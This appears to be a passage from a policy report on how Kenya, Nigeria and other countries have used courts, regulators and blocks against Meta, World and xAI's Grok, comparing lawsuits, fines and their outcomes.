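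Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company with a large office in Nairobi, supplied the people who reviewed Facebook posts from much of Africa. Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022 for himself and his colleagues. According to Nothias in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, Motaung alleged human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and obstruction of a trade union. Sama replied that he could not sue because he was a foreigner who did not live in Kenya.

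Meta decided in January 2023 to close the Nairobi hub that Sama ran. More than 180 moderators sued that March. They called the redundancies a sham and said Meta had told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire people who had worked for Sama.

Meta asked the labour court to drop it from both cases. It argued that its American and Irish companies had no real or virtual presence in Kenya, that the Kenyan constitution did not apply to them, and that Sama was the employer. Mercy Mutemi, the moderators' lawyer, answered that Facebook had millions of Kenyan users, earned money from them and paid Kenya's digital service tax. She cited an Australian ruling that the American games company Valve did business in Australia because it had many online customers there.

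The labour court kept Meta in both cases, and on 20 September 2024 the Court of Appeal of Kenya agreed in *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024). It held that a trial must settle whether Meta does business in Kenya, whether the violations happened there and whether Meta employed the moderators. Meta had raised these points without filing a sworn statement to support them.

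Meta lost its appeal against a ruling that it could be sued in Kenya (Musambi, Associated Press, 2024, *Appellate court rules that Meta can be sued in Kenya*). The judges did not decide that a company can be sued in a country just because it has users there, so a chatbot's developer could still argue that a website open to Kenyans is not a business in Kenya. It would probably need to support this with evidence about its users and income, which it might prefer not to disclose.

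The moderators had less success with temporary court orders. One judge treated Meta as their "true employer", partly because they worked in Facebook's own software. In June 2023 the court ordered Sama to keep paying them and Meta to provide medical and psychological care. Mediation later that year failed, and Mutemi accused the companies of using it to buy time. In December the court refused to hold Meta in contempt. The Court of Appeal later set aside the orders on working conditions, on the same day it rejected Meta's objection to jurisdiction, according to NTV Kenya's *Court of Appeal rules Meta can be sued in Kenyan courts*.

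### The link to AI data work

Sama also worked for OpenAI. Sama's staff in Nairobi labelled written descriptions of sexual abuse and violence, which OpenAI used to train a filter that keeps such material out of ChatGPT. Many of them took home less than $2 an hour. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes moderators for Meta, TikTok and ChatGPT making shared demands of the companies. Computer Weekly's *Kenyan workers win High Court appeal to take Meta to trial* describes the people suing Meta as content moderators and data labellers.

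A labeller could use the moderators' arguments against an AI developer, though OpenAI is not a defendant in these suits. In both moderation and labelling, a foreign company chooses the disturbing material and decides what workers should do with it, while a contractor is the formal employer. If a Kenyan court finds Meta responsible for its contractor's staff, developers that send labelling work to Nairobi will risk being held responsible for their contractors' staff too. Some may move the work to another country instead of improving conditions.

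The moderators' suits concern harm done in making or running a technology. They give little guidance on a developer's liability to a woman whose photograph its model has altered, since she never worked for its contractor. The lawsuit over Facebook's algorithm is more useful to her.

### Facebook's algorithm and the war in Ethiopia

Meareg Amare was a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University in Ethiopia. During the war that began in the Tigray region in 2020, a viral Facebook post identified him as Tigrayan and linked him to the Tigray People's Liberation Front, which was fighting the government. On 3 November 2021, three weeks after the first post against him, a group of men followed him home from the university and shot him dead.

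His son, Abrham Meareg, sued Meta in Nairobi in December 2022. Katiba Institute joined him, as did Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian legal adviser at Amnesty International who had also been a target of false posts. They say that Facebook's ranking algorithm, the software that decides which posts people see first, spread hatred, and that Meta was too slow to remove it. They want the court to make Meta demote viral hate and hire enough moderators who know the region's languages. They also want a $1.6 billion fund for victims.

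The claim depends on Meta having designed the system that chose which posts to promote, even though other people wrote them. This distinction also matters for chatbots. In Brazil, the agencies pursuing X made a stronger version of the argument when they called the company a co-author of Grok's pictures.

Meta said that it could not be subject to Kenyan law because it was not registered in Kenya. It also called the dispute contractual and pointed out that Facebook's terms of service require such disputes to be heard in American courts. An American court would probably have dismissed the claim, because section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives platforms broad immunity for what their users post.

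On 3 April 2025 Justice Lawrence Mugambi refused to strike out the case. According to Gathimba's *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (2026), the judge found that the centre in Nairobi where moderators reviewed Facebook content was a sufficient link to Kenya. Sama stopped that work in March 2023, but this did not help Meta because the centre had been open when the claimants sued. The judge also asked for a bench of several judges, because the petition raised new questions about digital rights and corporate responsibility across borders (Global Freedom of Expression's *Tekle Fisseha Mengistu and Katiba Institute and 1 Others vs Global Witness* (2025)).

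People in Nairobi were doing the moderation that the claimants call inadequate. This is the best answer to anyone who reasonably asks why Kenyan judges should decide how Facebook handles posts in Ethiopia about a man whom Ethiopians killed there. It also limits the ruling, because a developer whose staff and contractors are all outside Kenya could argue that the judge relied on a physical centre, which the developer does not have.

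The argument about terms of service would be weaker in a deepfake case. Chatbot companies also specify a foreign court in their terms, but a woman whose colleague uploaded her photograph may never have accepted those terms.

The case returned to court on 12 November 2026, nearly four years after it began, for a hearing on whether the claimants could add new evidence. The trial had still not started. In an opinion piece, Wairimu Gathimba argues that Kenya's government has effectively sided with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs.

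### World's iris scans

World, formerly Worldcoin, is a project of Tools for Humanity, an American company that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded. A metal sphere called the Orb scans people's irises so that they can later prove online that they are human. In mid-2023 thousands of people queued at a Nairobi conference centre to be scanned in return for cryptocurrency worth about 7,000 shillings (roughly $50).

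Kenya's data protection commissioner had been pursuing the company since March 2022, when she found that it was collecting sensitive data without being registered. In June 2022 she told it to restrict its processing. The company's lawyers replied in September that it would continue.

The government suspended the scans in early August 2023 in response to the queues. Within two weeks the High Court, at the commissioner's request, barred further collection and ordered the company to preserve the data it had collected since April (IAPP's *Kenya orders Worldcoin to cease iris scans, preserve collected data* (2023)). On 5 September the commissioner cancelled the registrations that Tools for Humanity had since obtained. Prosecutors later closed their own case, and in June 2024 the company announced that it would return to Kenya, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *High Court Declares Worldcoin’s Activities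 Illegal, Orders Biometric Data Deletion*.

Katiba Institute had already gone to court, in August 2023, and on 5 May 2025 Aburili ruled largely in its favour. She found that World's companies had:

- collected iris and face scans before registering;
- failed to carry out a proper data protection impact assessment, a study of the risks that Kenyan law requires before such processing;
- sent the data abroad without showing that it would be adequately protected there;
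- used the Orb without the approval that communications equipment needs.

She also held that people had not freely consented, because the reward could be irresistible to poor people who knew little about their rights and because Orb operators often accepted the terms for them. The second reason is more convincing. A $50 reward does not by itself make a choice invalid, since adults accept money for many things they would not do for free, but nobody can consent to terms that a stranger accepted on their behalf. Brazil's ANPD also objected to the payments, and in January 2025 it barred Tools for Humanity from paying Brazilians for iris scans.

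Aburili banned the companies from collecting more biometric data without a proper assessment or by paying people in cryptocurrency for their consent. She also gave them seven days to destroy the scans under the commissioner's supervision. The commissioner confirmed the deletion in a notice dated 20 January 2026, more than eight months after the deadline, according to Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans’ Worldcoin biometric data* (2026). Some of the delay may have been due to checking that the scans were gone. Katiba Institute, which had good reason to complain if it doubted the result, welcomed the deletion.

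World therefore obeyed the order, though apparently late. Outsiders still have to trust the commissioner's check. That check was difficult because World had stored the data on Amazon's servers in South Africa, according to CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi.

### What a claim against a model's developer would need

If Katiba Institute sued the developer of a chatbot that edits photographs to make people appear undressed, the World judgment would help it show that it may sue for the victims and that the Bill of Rights binds the developer. It could ask for a ban on processing Kenyans' photographs until the company had assessed the risks. The judge in the World case had strong reasons to issue such an order because World's companies had ignored the commissioner for more than a year. A court would have less reason to issue one against a developer that the commissioner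 had never contacted.

Jurisdiction would be harder to establish. World had Orbs and agents in Nairobi, and Meta had a contractor there, but Katiba Institute would have to rely on the developer's Kenyan users, its subscription income and any tax it pays in Kenya. In late 2024 Kenya replaced its digital service tax with one on foreign companies that have a "significant economic presence" there. A company that pays this tax would struggle to argue that it does no business in Kenya, although a tax rule does not determine which court may hear a case.

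The remedy might also fall short. Aburili ordered the destruction of the scans but did not mention any software that World might have trained on them. Similar wording in a case against an AI developer would cover stored photographs but perhaps not the model trained on them. Katiba Institute would need to ask for safeguards as well, and a judge would need technical help to find out whether they worked.

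World also had a reason to obey the judgment because it wanted to return to Kenya. A developer that earned almost nothing there might ignore a similar judgment.

### The commissioner and the cybercrime amendments

The data protection commissioner does not seem to have taken any enforcement action over a generative AI model, though the World case shows that she could. The act requires many companies to register before they process personal data, and to assess high-risk processing in advance. She could ask a chatbot company for its registration and its assessment, and cancel the registration if there was one. But a letter alone achieved little in the World case, where the scanning continued until the government and a court intervened.

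Victims may also be unable to get compensation through the commissioner. A judge recently set aside the commissioner's award of 1.25 million shillings (about $9,700) against a clinic over a security camera because the clinic had not had a hearing. The complaint returns to the commissioner in January 2027. The judge also said that the act gives the commissioner no express power to decide damages, according to Rijo (2026), in *Kenyan clinic Nutrihealth wins rehearing of KSh 1.25m CCTV privacy award*. If other judges take the same view, a woman in a sexualised deepfake would have to go to court for compensation.

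Kenya is also replacing its Data Commissioner. Ngugi (2026), in *Lydia Chelagat Nominated as Kenya’s Data Commissioner to Succeed Immaculate Kassait*, reported in November that the National Assembly still had to vet Chelagat. With Kenya's AI bill stalled in the Senate, much of the country's response will depend on whether she treats AI-generated images as a data protection problem, as Brazil's ANPD did.

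In October 2025 President William Ruto signed amendments to the Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act. They let a committee made up largely of security and other government officials order the blocking of any website or application that promotes unlawful activities, sexual content involving minors, terrorism or religious extremism. They also widened the offence of cyber-harassment, which carries a fine of up to 20 million shillings (about $155,000) or ten years in prison.

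The government presented the changes as protection against online abuse. The Kenya Human Rights Commission, a nongovernmental group, and the musician and activist Reuben Kigame challenged them in court, arguing that the wording was so vague that officials could use it against critics. Within a week of the signing, the High Court suspended parts of the harassment offence until it could hear the case in full, but it did not suspend the blocking power.

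This was an unfortunate result for victims of sexualised deepfakes. The suspended clauses cover indecent or grossly offensive messages, and a fake nude would have fitted that description well. The blocking power helps victims much less, as the blocks on Grok showed. It is also more dangerous because, like Indonesia's rule, it could be used against political speech, and the amendments do not clearly require a judge to approve a block.

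### Years in court, and what claimants received

| Case | Begun | Position in late 2026 | What the claimants have received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motaung against Meta and Sama | May 2022 | Cleared for trial | No damages |
| Dismissed moderators against Meta and its contractors | March 2023 | Cleared for trial | Temporary orders, some of which the Court of Appeal set aside |
| Meareg, Tekle and Katiba Institute against Meta | December 2022 | Dispute over new evidence | No damages and no order on the algorithm |
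| Katiba Institute against World's companies | August 2023 | Judgment in May 2025, deletion confirmed in January 2026 | Deletion of the scans, but no compensation |

World's opponents did better partly because they asked for less. A court can order a company to delete data without working out what harm each person suffered. The regulator also supported them, and Aburili relied on the commissioner's detailed account of what the companies had done. The people suing Meta have had to gather their own evidence against a company that could afford to appeal every ruling. Motaung needed about 20 months just to get permission to deliver his court papers to Meta in the United States and Ireland.

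The delay has also weakened the moderators' position. In April 2026 Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after losing another Meta contract (Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026)). By November it was liquidating and blaming lawsuits (Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026)). Supporters of the outsourcing industry can fairly argue that litigation puts jobs at risk, though losing a client that supported more than a thousand jobs must have hurt Sama too. If Sama has no money left, a judgment against it alone will be worth little, and the moderators will have to prove that Meta was responsible for them.

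New claimants are still coming forward. Thirty former moderators are suing Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings in total, or about $930,000 each (Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). Ngugi (2026) reported in November, in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, that the Oversight Lab, an African group that campaigns for accountability in technology, wants compensation for data workers, investigations of the companies and tighter rules for outsourcing. By then, Nigeria had made the company pay a fine without any of Meta's users having to sue.

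A woman depicted in a fake nude would need a temporary order now more than damages in five years, and Kenyan judges can act quickly. The dismissed moderators filed their petition on 17 March 2023 and had temporary orders by 20 March, before the court had heard from Meta. But when they later accused Meta of disobeying the court, they failed to have it held in contempt.

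## Nigeria: fining Meta under consumer law

In Nigeria, two public bodies investigated Meta and fined it themselves, while claimants in Kenya have spent years trying to bring the company to trial. The Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC) fined Meta $220 million in July 2024 over WhatsApp's privacy policy. Seven months later, the Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC) demanded $32.8 million over Meta's use of personal data for advertising. Neither case was about an AI model. But the FCCPC punished Meta partly for giving Nigerians less control over their data than it gave Europeans, and AI developers also offer different safeguards in different countries.

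### Privacy as a competition problem

A company has a dominant position if it can largely ignore how customers and rivals react. It abuses that position when it uses this freedom to harm customers or shut out competitors. The usual sign of harm is a higher price, but WhatsApp is free. Its users provide their data in exchange for the service, so the company can worsen the terms by collecting more data or removing a choice. Someone who dislikes the change can install Signal, a rival messaging app, but that helps little if everyone they know uses WhatsApp.

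Nigeria's 2018 act combines competition and consumer law, which let the FCCPC pursue this whole argument. The act covers anyone who supplies services into Nigeria, so it could apply to Meta even without an office there. It also requires the FCCPC to enforce other consumer protection laws, which the FCCPC took to include the country's 2019 data protection regulation. The *Investigative Report of the Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission* (2023), a joint report with the NDPC, lists theories of abuse that include the loss of users' data rights, excessive costs to consumers and the bundling of necessary data with unnecessary data.

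The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 writes in *Nigerian Meta decision* (2024) that different authorities in the European Union examined the same WhatsApp policy with little coordination. Nigeria's arrangement also gave the FCCPC a fallback, because the act's rules on unfair terms apply to any supplier. Findings under those rules could have survived even if a court had decided that WhatsApp was not dominant.

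### How WhatsApp got users to agree

In January 2021 WhatsApp told users worldwide to accept a new privacy policy by 8 February to keep using the app. After an outcry, it moved the deadline to 15 May. Meta said the changes concerned messages to businesses, not private chats between friends, according to *Examining the FCCPC's Sanction of Meta Inc*, a commentary by the law firm TNP. The FCCPC began looking into the policy that May and sent Meta its preliminary findings in June.

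The FCCPC concluded that users had not freely agreed. WhatsApp had first warned that people who refused would lose access. It dropped that threat, but its prompts appeared increasingly often and eventually lost the arrow that let people return to their chats. Meta replied that no Nigerian had lost an account or any function. The FCCPC had screenshots in which the prompt covered more than 95% of the screen. These undermine Meta's claim about lost functions, though they don't show how many people saw the prompt.

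The FCCPC also counted the kinds of metadata (information about users and their messages, but not the messages themselves) that each service collected. WhatsApp collected 44, while Signal and Telegram collected four each. The count is a crude measure, because it gives every item the same weight and WhatsApp offers business features that Signal lacks. The FCCPC asked Meta to list the data and explain why it collected each item, but Meta replied only in general terms that all of it was necessary.

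Meta hurt its credibility further by handing over an altered copy of its 2019 policy. The original had let some users refuse to share their account information with Facebook. The Internet Archive's copy of the policy from 12 January 2021 includes that clause, but WhatsApp had removed it by 16 January. Meta admitted supplying the altered text but called the change insubstantial, because only people who joined before a 2016 update had ever been given the choice.

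That explanation helped the FCCPC, because WhatsApp had kept working for the people who refused and so evidently did not need to share their data with Facebook to provide the service.

### Less choice for Nigerians than for Europeans

WhatsApp's European policy gave users a right to object when the company used their data for marketing or for its own "legitimate interests". The Nigerian policy lacked this right, and Nigerians could withdraw their consent only by deleting their accounts. The FCCPC also noted that the word "consent" appeared ten times in the European policy and once in the Nigerian one, though the word count is weak evidence of unequal treatment.

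Meta answered that WhatsApp Ireland Limited served Europeans while WhatsApp LLC served everyone else, and that the two policies reflected different laws. The FCCPC treated this as an admission. It reasoned that if Meta adapted its policies to local law, and Nigeria's 2019 regulation closely followed Europe's, Nigerians should have received protection similar to that of Europeans.

Nigerians had a stronger claim than Europeans to be asked for consent. European law accepted legitimate interest as an alternative to consent, but the 2019 Nigerian regulation did not, so the company needed consent except in four situations where using the data was necessary.

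Enforcement probably explains the different treatment better than the wording of the laws. European authorities can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, and Meta had good reason to expect them to. Nigeria had no comparable record of enforcement against foreign platforms. A company might understandably spend more on compliance in Europe for this reason, but it is a poor legal defence, because a law binds a company even before a regulator has enforced it.

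### Meta's appeal

The FCCPC rejected as inadequate the remedies Meta offered in April 2024. Besides the penalty, its final order that July required Meta to stop sharing WhatsApp users' data with Facebook companies and third parties without voluntary consent, and to restore its 2016 data-sharing model, according to Mondaq's *The Cost of Consent*. Meta also had to add an opt-in screen that both commissions would approve in advance.

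Meta appealed to the Competition and Consumer Protection Tribunal, which reviews the FCCPC's decisions. On 25 April 2025 the tribunal upheld the penalty and almost all of the order, and added $35,000 for the cost of the investigation, according to FCCPC's *Violations* (2025). It set aside one part, Order 7, because it lacked a sufficient legal basis. Meta had raised several objections:

- It questioned the FCCPC's power over data protection. The tribunal answered that section 104 of the 2018 act lets the FCCPC regulate competition and consumer protection even in industries with their own regulators.
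- It said the FCCPC had denied it a fair hearing, partly by setting the penalty without letting Meta see and answer the calculation, as Nairametrics' *FCCPC reacts to WhatsApp's alleged threat to leave Nigeria* (2024) reported. The tribunal held that Meta had had ample opportunity to respond.
- It denied abusing a dominant position, since users could choose other services such as TikTok, according to 21st Century Chronicle. The tribunal found that the FCCPC had properly established the abuse, according to the legal guide Chambers' *Merger Control 2025* (2025).
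- It called consent for each item of data impossible and extremely expensive, and urged the tribunal not to rely on foreign laws, as Nairametrics' *Tribunal orders Meta, WhatsApp to pay FCCPC $220 million fine* (2025) reported. The tribunal held that the policy broke Nigerian law and kept the consent requirement.

Meta's best complaint was probably about how the fine was calculated. Three years of letters and meetings gave the company many chances to answer the accusations, but answering them is different from contesting the amount.

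Meta's objection to the use of foreign law was much weaker. The FCCPC applied a Nigerian regulation and used Meta's European policy as evidence of what the company could do. A company that claims a safeguard is impossible has to explain why it already offers it elsewhere. Meta could fairly reply that a general right to object is easier to provide than separate consent for 44 kinds of data. But it could also have reduced that burden by collecting less data.

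### The threat to leave

After the tribunal's ruling, Meta warned that it might reconsider its Nigerian operations if the regulatory environment became "increasingly unfavourable", according to *Meta threatens to exit Nigeria after $290m fine for 'violations'*, a statement by the West African media freedom group MFWA. The $290 million included fines from the NDPC and the advertising regulator. Reports of a possible exit had also circulated in August 2024, soon after the FCCPC's order.

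Meta's threat was aimed partly at the public. More than 50 million Nigerians use WhatsApp, according to DW's *Nigeria fines Meta $220 million over data violations* (2024), and a shutdown would have hurt them long before it hurt Meta's finances. On 3 May the FCCPC accused the company of trying to provoke a public reaction against the ruling. The FCCPC's *Quitting Nigeria Does Not Absolve Meta of Liability* (2025) also pointed to much larger penalties in Texas and the European Union, which it said Meta had complied with without threatening to leave.

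That comparison was wrong, because Meta had warned in its annual report published in February 2022 that it would probably be unable to offer Facebook and Instagram in Europe without a new arrangement for sending data to the United States. Meta stayed in Europe, and it stayed in Nigeria too. The tribunal had given it 60 days from 30 April to pay, according to Legit.ng's *WhatsApp, Meta To Pay $220 Million Fines As Tribunal Dismisses Appeal*. Two months after that deadline, WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram were still running, but neither side would say whether Meta had paid, according to Techpoint Africa's *Meta threatened to exit Nigeria over $220m fine* (2025). Neither seems to have announced a payment or a further appeal since.

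A threat to withdraw is more credible for new products, such as the AI tools that Meta withdrew from Brazil in 2024. A company loses little by holding back a new AI feature, because few people depend on it yet, but switching off an established messaging service would send tens of millions of users to its competitors.

### The data protection commission's settlement

The NDPC opened its own investigation in September 2023 after a petition by the Personal Data Protection Awareness Initiative, according to allAfrica's *$32.8 Million Fine Dispute*. The investigation covered the data of more than 60 million Nigerians. In February 2025 the NDPC found that Meta had not obtained proper consent for behavioural advertising, which selects advertisements based on people's online activity. It imposed a "remedial fee" of $32.8 million and eight corrective orders.

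Meta asked the Federal High Court to quash the orders, arguing that the NDPC had denied it a fair hearing. In March a judge refused to suspend them while the case continued. On 3 October, the day he was due to rule, the two sides told him they wanted to settle. They signed an agreement on 30 October, and the judge adopted it as a judgment on 3 November. The terms were not made public.

The newspaper Premium Times later obtained certified copies and compared the settlement with the original orders, in an investigation republished as allAfrica's *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026):

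| Subject | NDPC's orders, February 2025 | Settlement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural advertising | Obtain express, specific and unambiguous consent | Rely on an appropriate legal ground |
| Sending data abroad | Stop unless the NDPC approves | Provide safeguards |
| People who do not use Meta's services | Stop collecting their data from users | No specific term |
| Treatment compared with the EU and US | Offer Nigerians similar opportunities | No term |
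| Payment | $32.8 million | The NDPC's legal fees |

Under the settlement, Meta admitted no wrongdoing and promised to use its "best endeavours" to improve its data protection measures. The NDPC set its orders aside and gave up the right to bring new proceedings over the same matters. Iliya-Ezekiel Ndatse, a data protection lawyer, told Premium Times that the law already required what Meta had promised. He also saw no strong evidence of a noticeable change for Nigerian users.

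The NDPC disputes that it cancelled the fine. Its spokesperson, Itunu Dosekun, said the commission had reduced the amount, Meta had paid part of it to the government, and joint awareness campaigns and other projects replaced the rest, according to TheNigeriaLawyer. He did not disclose the sum. Both accounts could be true if Meta paid under a separate arrangement, but the court-approved agreement required it to pay only the lawyers. PPC Land's *Meta settles Nigerian privacy case for $32.8 million* reported that Meta had paid the full amount, which is hard to reconcile with a settlement that set aside the order to pay it.

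Dosekun defended the deal as a way to correct breaches without driving businesses away. A regulator can reasonably trade a fine for better conduct, especially if it fears losing in court. But the NDPC replaced specific duties on Meta, such as seeking consent before behavioural advertising, with general ones. The Data Privacy Lawyers Association of Nigeria has threatened to sue the NDPC, arguing that it had no authority to bargain the fee away.

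South Africa's data regulator also settled with Meta in November 2025, ending a dispute over WhatsApp's updated policy, according to MISA, a southern African media freedom group. The regulator could have fined Meta at most 10 million rand (roughly $580,000).

### Could the same reasoning cover an AI model?

If a chatbot company let Europeans refuse to have their conversations used for training but gave Nigerians no such choice, the FCCPC could repeat its WhatsApp argument almost unchanged. The company needs a person's question to answer it but does not need to keep it for training, so a policy that forces users to accept both uses would bundle necessary data with unnecessary data. The FCCPC also treated unequal protection as an "obnoxious" practice under consumer law, which would help it against a developer with too few Nigerian users to be dominant.

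A developer would have a better defence now than Meta had. Nigeria's data protection act of 2023 recognises legitimate interest as a ground for using personal data, so a developer that can't show the use was necessary no longer has to rely on consent. Nigerians could probably still expect at least the notice and opt-out that Meta had to give Brazilians.

The unequal treatment argument would also be much weaker for safeguards that only Europe's AI Act requires. The FCCPC won because Nigeria already had a data protection rule like Europe's. Nigeria has no equivalent of the AI Act, so a developer that tested a model more thoroughly for the European market could say that the laws differ.

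The FCCPC's approach also leaves a gap for sexualised deepfakes, because the 2018 act protects people who buy goods or receive services. It probably does not cover a woman whose colleague uploads her photograph to a chatbot. One of the NDPC's orders would have suited her case better. In it, the NDPC told Meta that users' consent "is not a lawful basis" for collecting other people's data and sending it to foreign servers. A foreign chatbot does much the same when a user gives it someone else's picture. But the settlement set that order aside before any court had ruled on whether it was correct, so she would have to make the argument from the beginning.

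Assistants built into WhatsApp fit the FCCPC's case more closely. Meta AI, the company's chatbot, became available in Nigeria in April 2024, and users could ignore its button in WhatsApp but not remove it. The tribunal has already accepted that WhatsApp is dominant, so the FCCPC could argue that Meta was using its dominance in messaging to promote a second product. Italy's competition authority began investigating Meta on similar grounds in July 2025. Meta's best reply would be that the assistant is free and optional. An unwanted button is less intrusive than a prompt that fills the screen until the user agrees.

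More seriously, Meta began using conversations with Meta AI to select advertisements in December 2025, but initially left out the European Union, Britain and South Korea. Nigerians again received less protection from Meta than Europeans did, this time over their conversations with an AI model. The NDPC might have trouble acting because it promised in a settlement not to reopen the dispute over behavioural advertising, although it could argue that chatbot conversations are a new matter. The FCCPC was not a party to that settlement and made no such promise.

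## What gives a country leverage over a foreign developer

A bigger penalty apparently does not give a country more leverage, if leverage is measured by what the company does afterwards. Nigeria fined Meta $220 million, and months later neither side would say whether the company had paid. The Philippines imposed no fine, but it blocked Grok for five days and obtained a promise that the local version would no longer have the features people use to make sexualised deepfakes.

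### The cases side by side

The table has nine rows for eight countries because Brazil acted against both Meta and X. For Grok, the measured period starts on 29 December 2025, the first day of the Center for Countering Digital Hate's count. For Kenya, it starts in March 2022, when the data protection commissioner found that World was collecting sensitive data without registration. For Nigeria, it starts in January 2021, when WhatsApp announced its new policy.

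| Case | Tool | Time to first order | Company's response | Reach of the change | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Meta's AI training | Preventive measure | 6 days | Withdrew AI tools, then accepted conditions | Local | No published test |
| Brazil, Grok | Joint recommendation, then order | 22 days, then 44 | Denied control; removed 5,300 posts | X claims a worldwide block | Agencies' tests found failures |
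| India, Grok | Threat to immunity | 4 days | Blocked 3,500 items, deleted 600 accounts | Removals only | None published |
| Indonesia, Grok | Block | 12 days | Sent a plan for safeguards | Unclear | Ministry promised tests, published none |
| Malaysia, Grok | Notices, then block | 5 days, then 13 | Pointed to user reports, then confirmed new measures | Unclear | "Initial confirmation" |
| Philippines, Grok | Block | 18 days | Promised a reduced version | Local | Officials reported a check, without details |
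| Mexico, Polytechnic student | Criminal charges against the user | Same month as discovery | Nobody approached the toolmaker | None | Not applicable |
| Kenya, World | Regulator's instruction, then court orders | 3 months, then 17 | Ignored the regulator, obeyed the court late | Local | Commissioner confirmed deletion |
| Nigeria, Meta | Fine and corrective order | 42 months | Appealed, threatened to leave, stayed | None visible | None published |

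The Kenyan and Nigerian cases concern iris scans and messaging data, so we can only guess from them how an AI developer would behave. The fast responses were all provisional or informal. Nigeria took longest, partly because it finished an investigation before ordering anything, and an appeal left its decision almost unchanged.

### Which explanation fits

Market size explains little. India has the most people of the eight countries in the table, and X answered its ministry by removing some posts and accounts. Malaysia has about 35 million people, and X's representatives met its regulator ten days after the block began. Malaysia also brings in little of Meta's revenue. Communications minister Fahmi Fadzil put Meta's 2023 revenue there at about 2.5 billion ringgit, according to The Vibes, a figure that Meta says lacks context. That is roughly $550 million, or 0.4% of Meta's $135 billion worldwide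 revenue that year. But Malaysia is the smallest of the eight, so the table doesn't show how companies respond to much smaller countries. A company might ignore a country of two million people.

A local subsidiary or local assets matter most when a country uses fines or lawsuits. Brazil's Supreme Court collected X's fines in 2024 because it could freeze bank accounts, including Starlink's. In 2026, X's Brazilian subsidiary said in letters that it controlled nothing, and the agencies did not go to court for its money. The three governments that blocked Grok did not need X to have local assets.

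The power to block has the best record of getting a company to negotiate. xAI answered a reporter's question about the first two blocks with a three-word dismissal, but X sent the Indonesian minister a detailed plan. The case that blocking gets a model fixed is much weaker, because none of the three governments published evidence that the promised safeguards worked. In Brazil in 2024, Meta gave way without a block, although the ANPD had the power to ban its use of Brazilians' data altogether.

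Independence and funding do not explain how quickly authorities acted. An Indonesian ministry acted faster than Nigeria's specialised commissions, and Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, got Meta to accept its terms while relying on borrowed staff. Specialist authorities do seem more likely to carry out checks. In the table, only Brazil's agencies and Kenya's data commissioner described a test of the product or confirmed a deletion. Until August 2026, however, the ANPD had collected only 14,400 reais ($2,798) in fines, all from a telemarketing microenterprise, according to The Brazilian Report's *Brazil's data protection watchdog fines TikTok* (2026).

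The last possible source of leverage is acting at the same time as other countries. Wherever a country acted alone, the company changed its conduct only in that country, if at all. The one worldwide change in the table, if X's account is right, came when governments on several continents pressed the company within the same three weeks. That fits this explanation well, but it is a single episode, and the harm was also unusually visible and easy to condemn.

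A government may also appear to have leverage because its request costs the developer little. World could delete scans and Meta could send emails without changing how they made money elsewhere. Opt-in consent for advertising would have cost Meta much more, and Meta fought that demand in Nigeria until one regulator dropped it.

### What moved xAI

X and xAI's changes to Grok have dates, which makes it possible to test whether the blocks caused them.

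| Date (2025–26) | Pressure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December | Public anger | Grok's account posts an apology |
| 2–8 January | Letters from India and Malaysia, contact from Ofcom, EU order to preserve documents | None announced |
| 9 January | | Image tools on X restricted to paying users |
| 10–12 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok; Ofcom opens an investigation | None announced |
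| 14 January | California opens an investigation | Limits on editing photographs of real people; promise to geoblock |
| 16 January | The Philippines blocks Grok | None announced |
| 20 January | Brazil's joint recommendation | Claimed worldwide block on images made without consent |
| 21 January–1 February | Talks with the three blocking governments | Separate assurances to each |

The paywall of 9 January came before any block, though Indonesia had already threatened one. The changes of 14 January followed two blocks and the British investigation. The promise to geoblock images only where they were illegal suggests the company was responding to Britain, where specific offences covered such images. If it had mainly wanted to get back online in Indonesia and Malaysia, it would probably have started with commitments to those two governments, but those came a week or more later.

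The shared date of 20 January is weak evidence that Brazil's recommendation led X to make the change. X gave that date a week later in a letter to the Brazilian agencies, as Dias reported, and its engineers are unlikely to have designed and released a worldwide filter within hours of receiving the recommendation. X may have had the change ready, or it may have had an interest in choosing a date that made it look prompt. In the second round of Reuters tests, on 27 and 28 January, about a week after the claimed block, two thirds of the attempts still succeeded.

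The blocks therefore seem to explain the separate promises, while pressure from larger markets seems the better explanation for the changes to the product. I would not put much weight on the second explanation, because the blocks also made the scandal bigger and may have emboldened the British and Californian authorities.

Three US senators had also asked Apple and Google around 9 January to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Removal would have hurt X far more than a block in any of the eight countries. Companies rarely publish their reasons, and the dates alone don't show whether a company was responding to a threat or to the action that followed it.

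American courts may eventually supply better evidence. In November 2026 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns X and xAI, under their consumer protection laws. They accuse it of assuring people that the platform was safe while Grok made sexualised images of real people, including children (Neto 2026, *Os escândalos do Grok com a sexualização de menores não acabam*). Brazil's agencies had made a similar consumer-law argument in January. The American states can demand the company's internal emails, which might show which government its staff were worried about.

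### What a fine is worth

Meta's worldwide revenue in 2024 was $164.5 billion, or about $18.7 million an hour. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, is a private company, and press reports put its 2024 revenue at about $155 billion, or $17.6 million an hour.

| Penalty | In dollars | Sum | Worldwide revenue it equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 reais a day, threatened against Meta in Brazil | $8,800 | 8,800 ÷ 5,200 | 1.7 seconds for each day of disobedience |
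| 153.7 million reais, ByteDance in Brazil | $29.9 million | 29.9 ÷ 17.6 | 1.7 hours |
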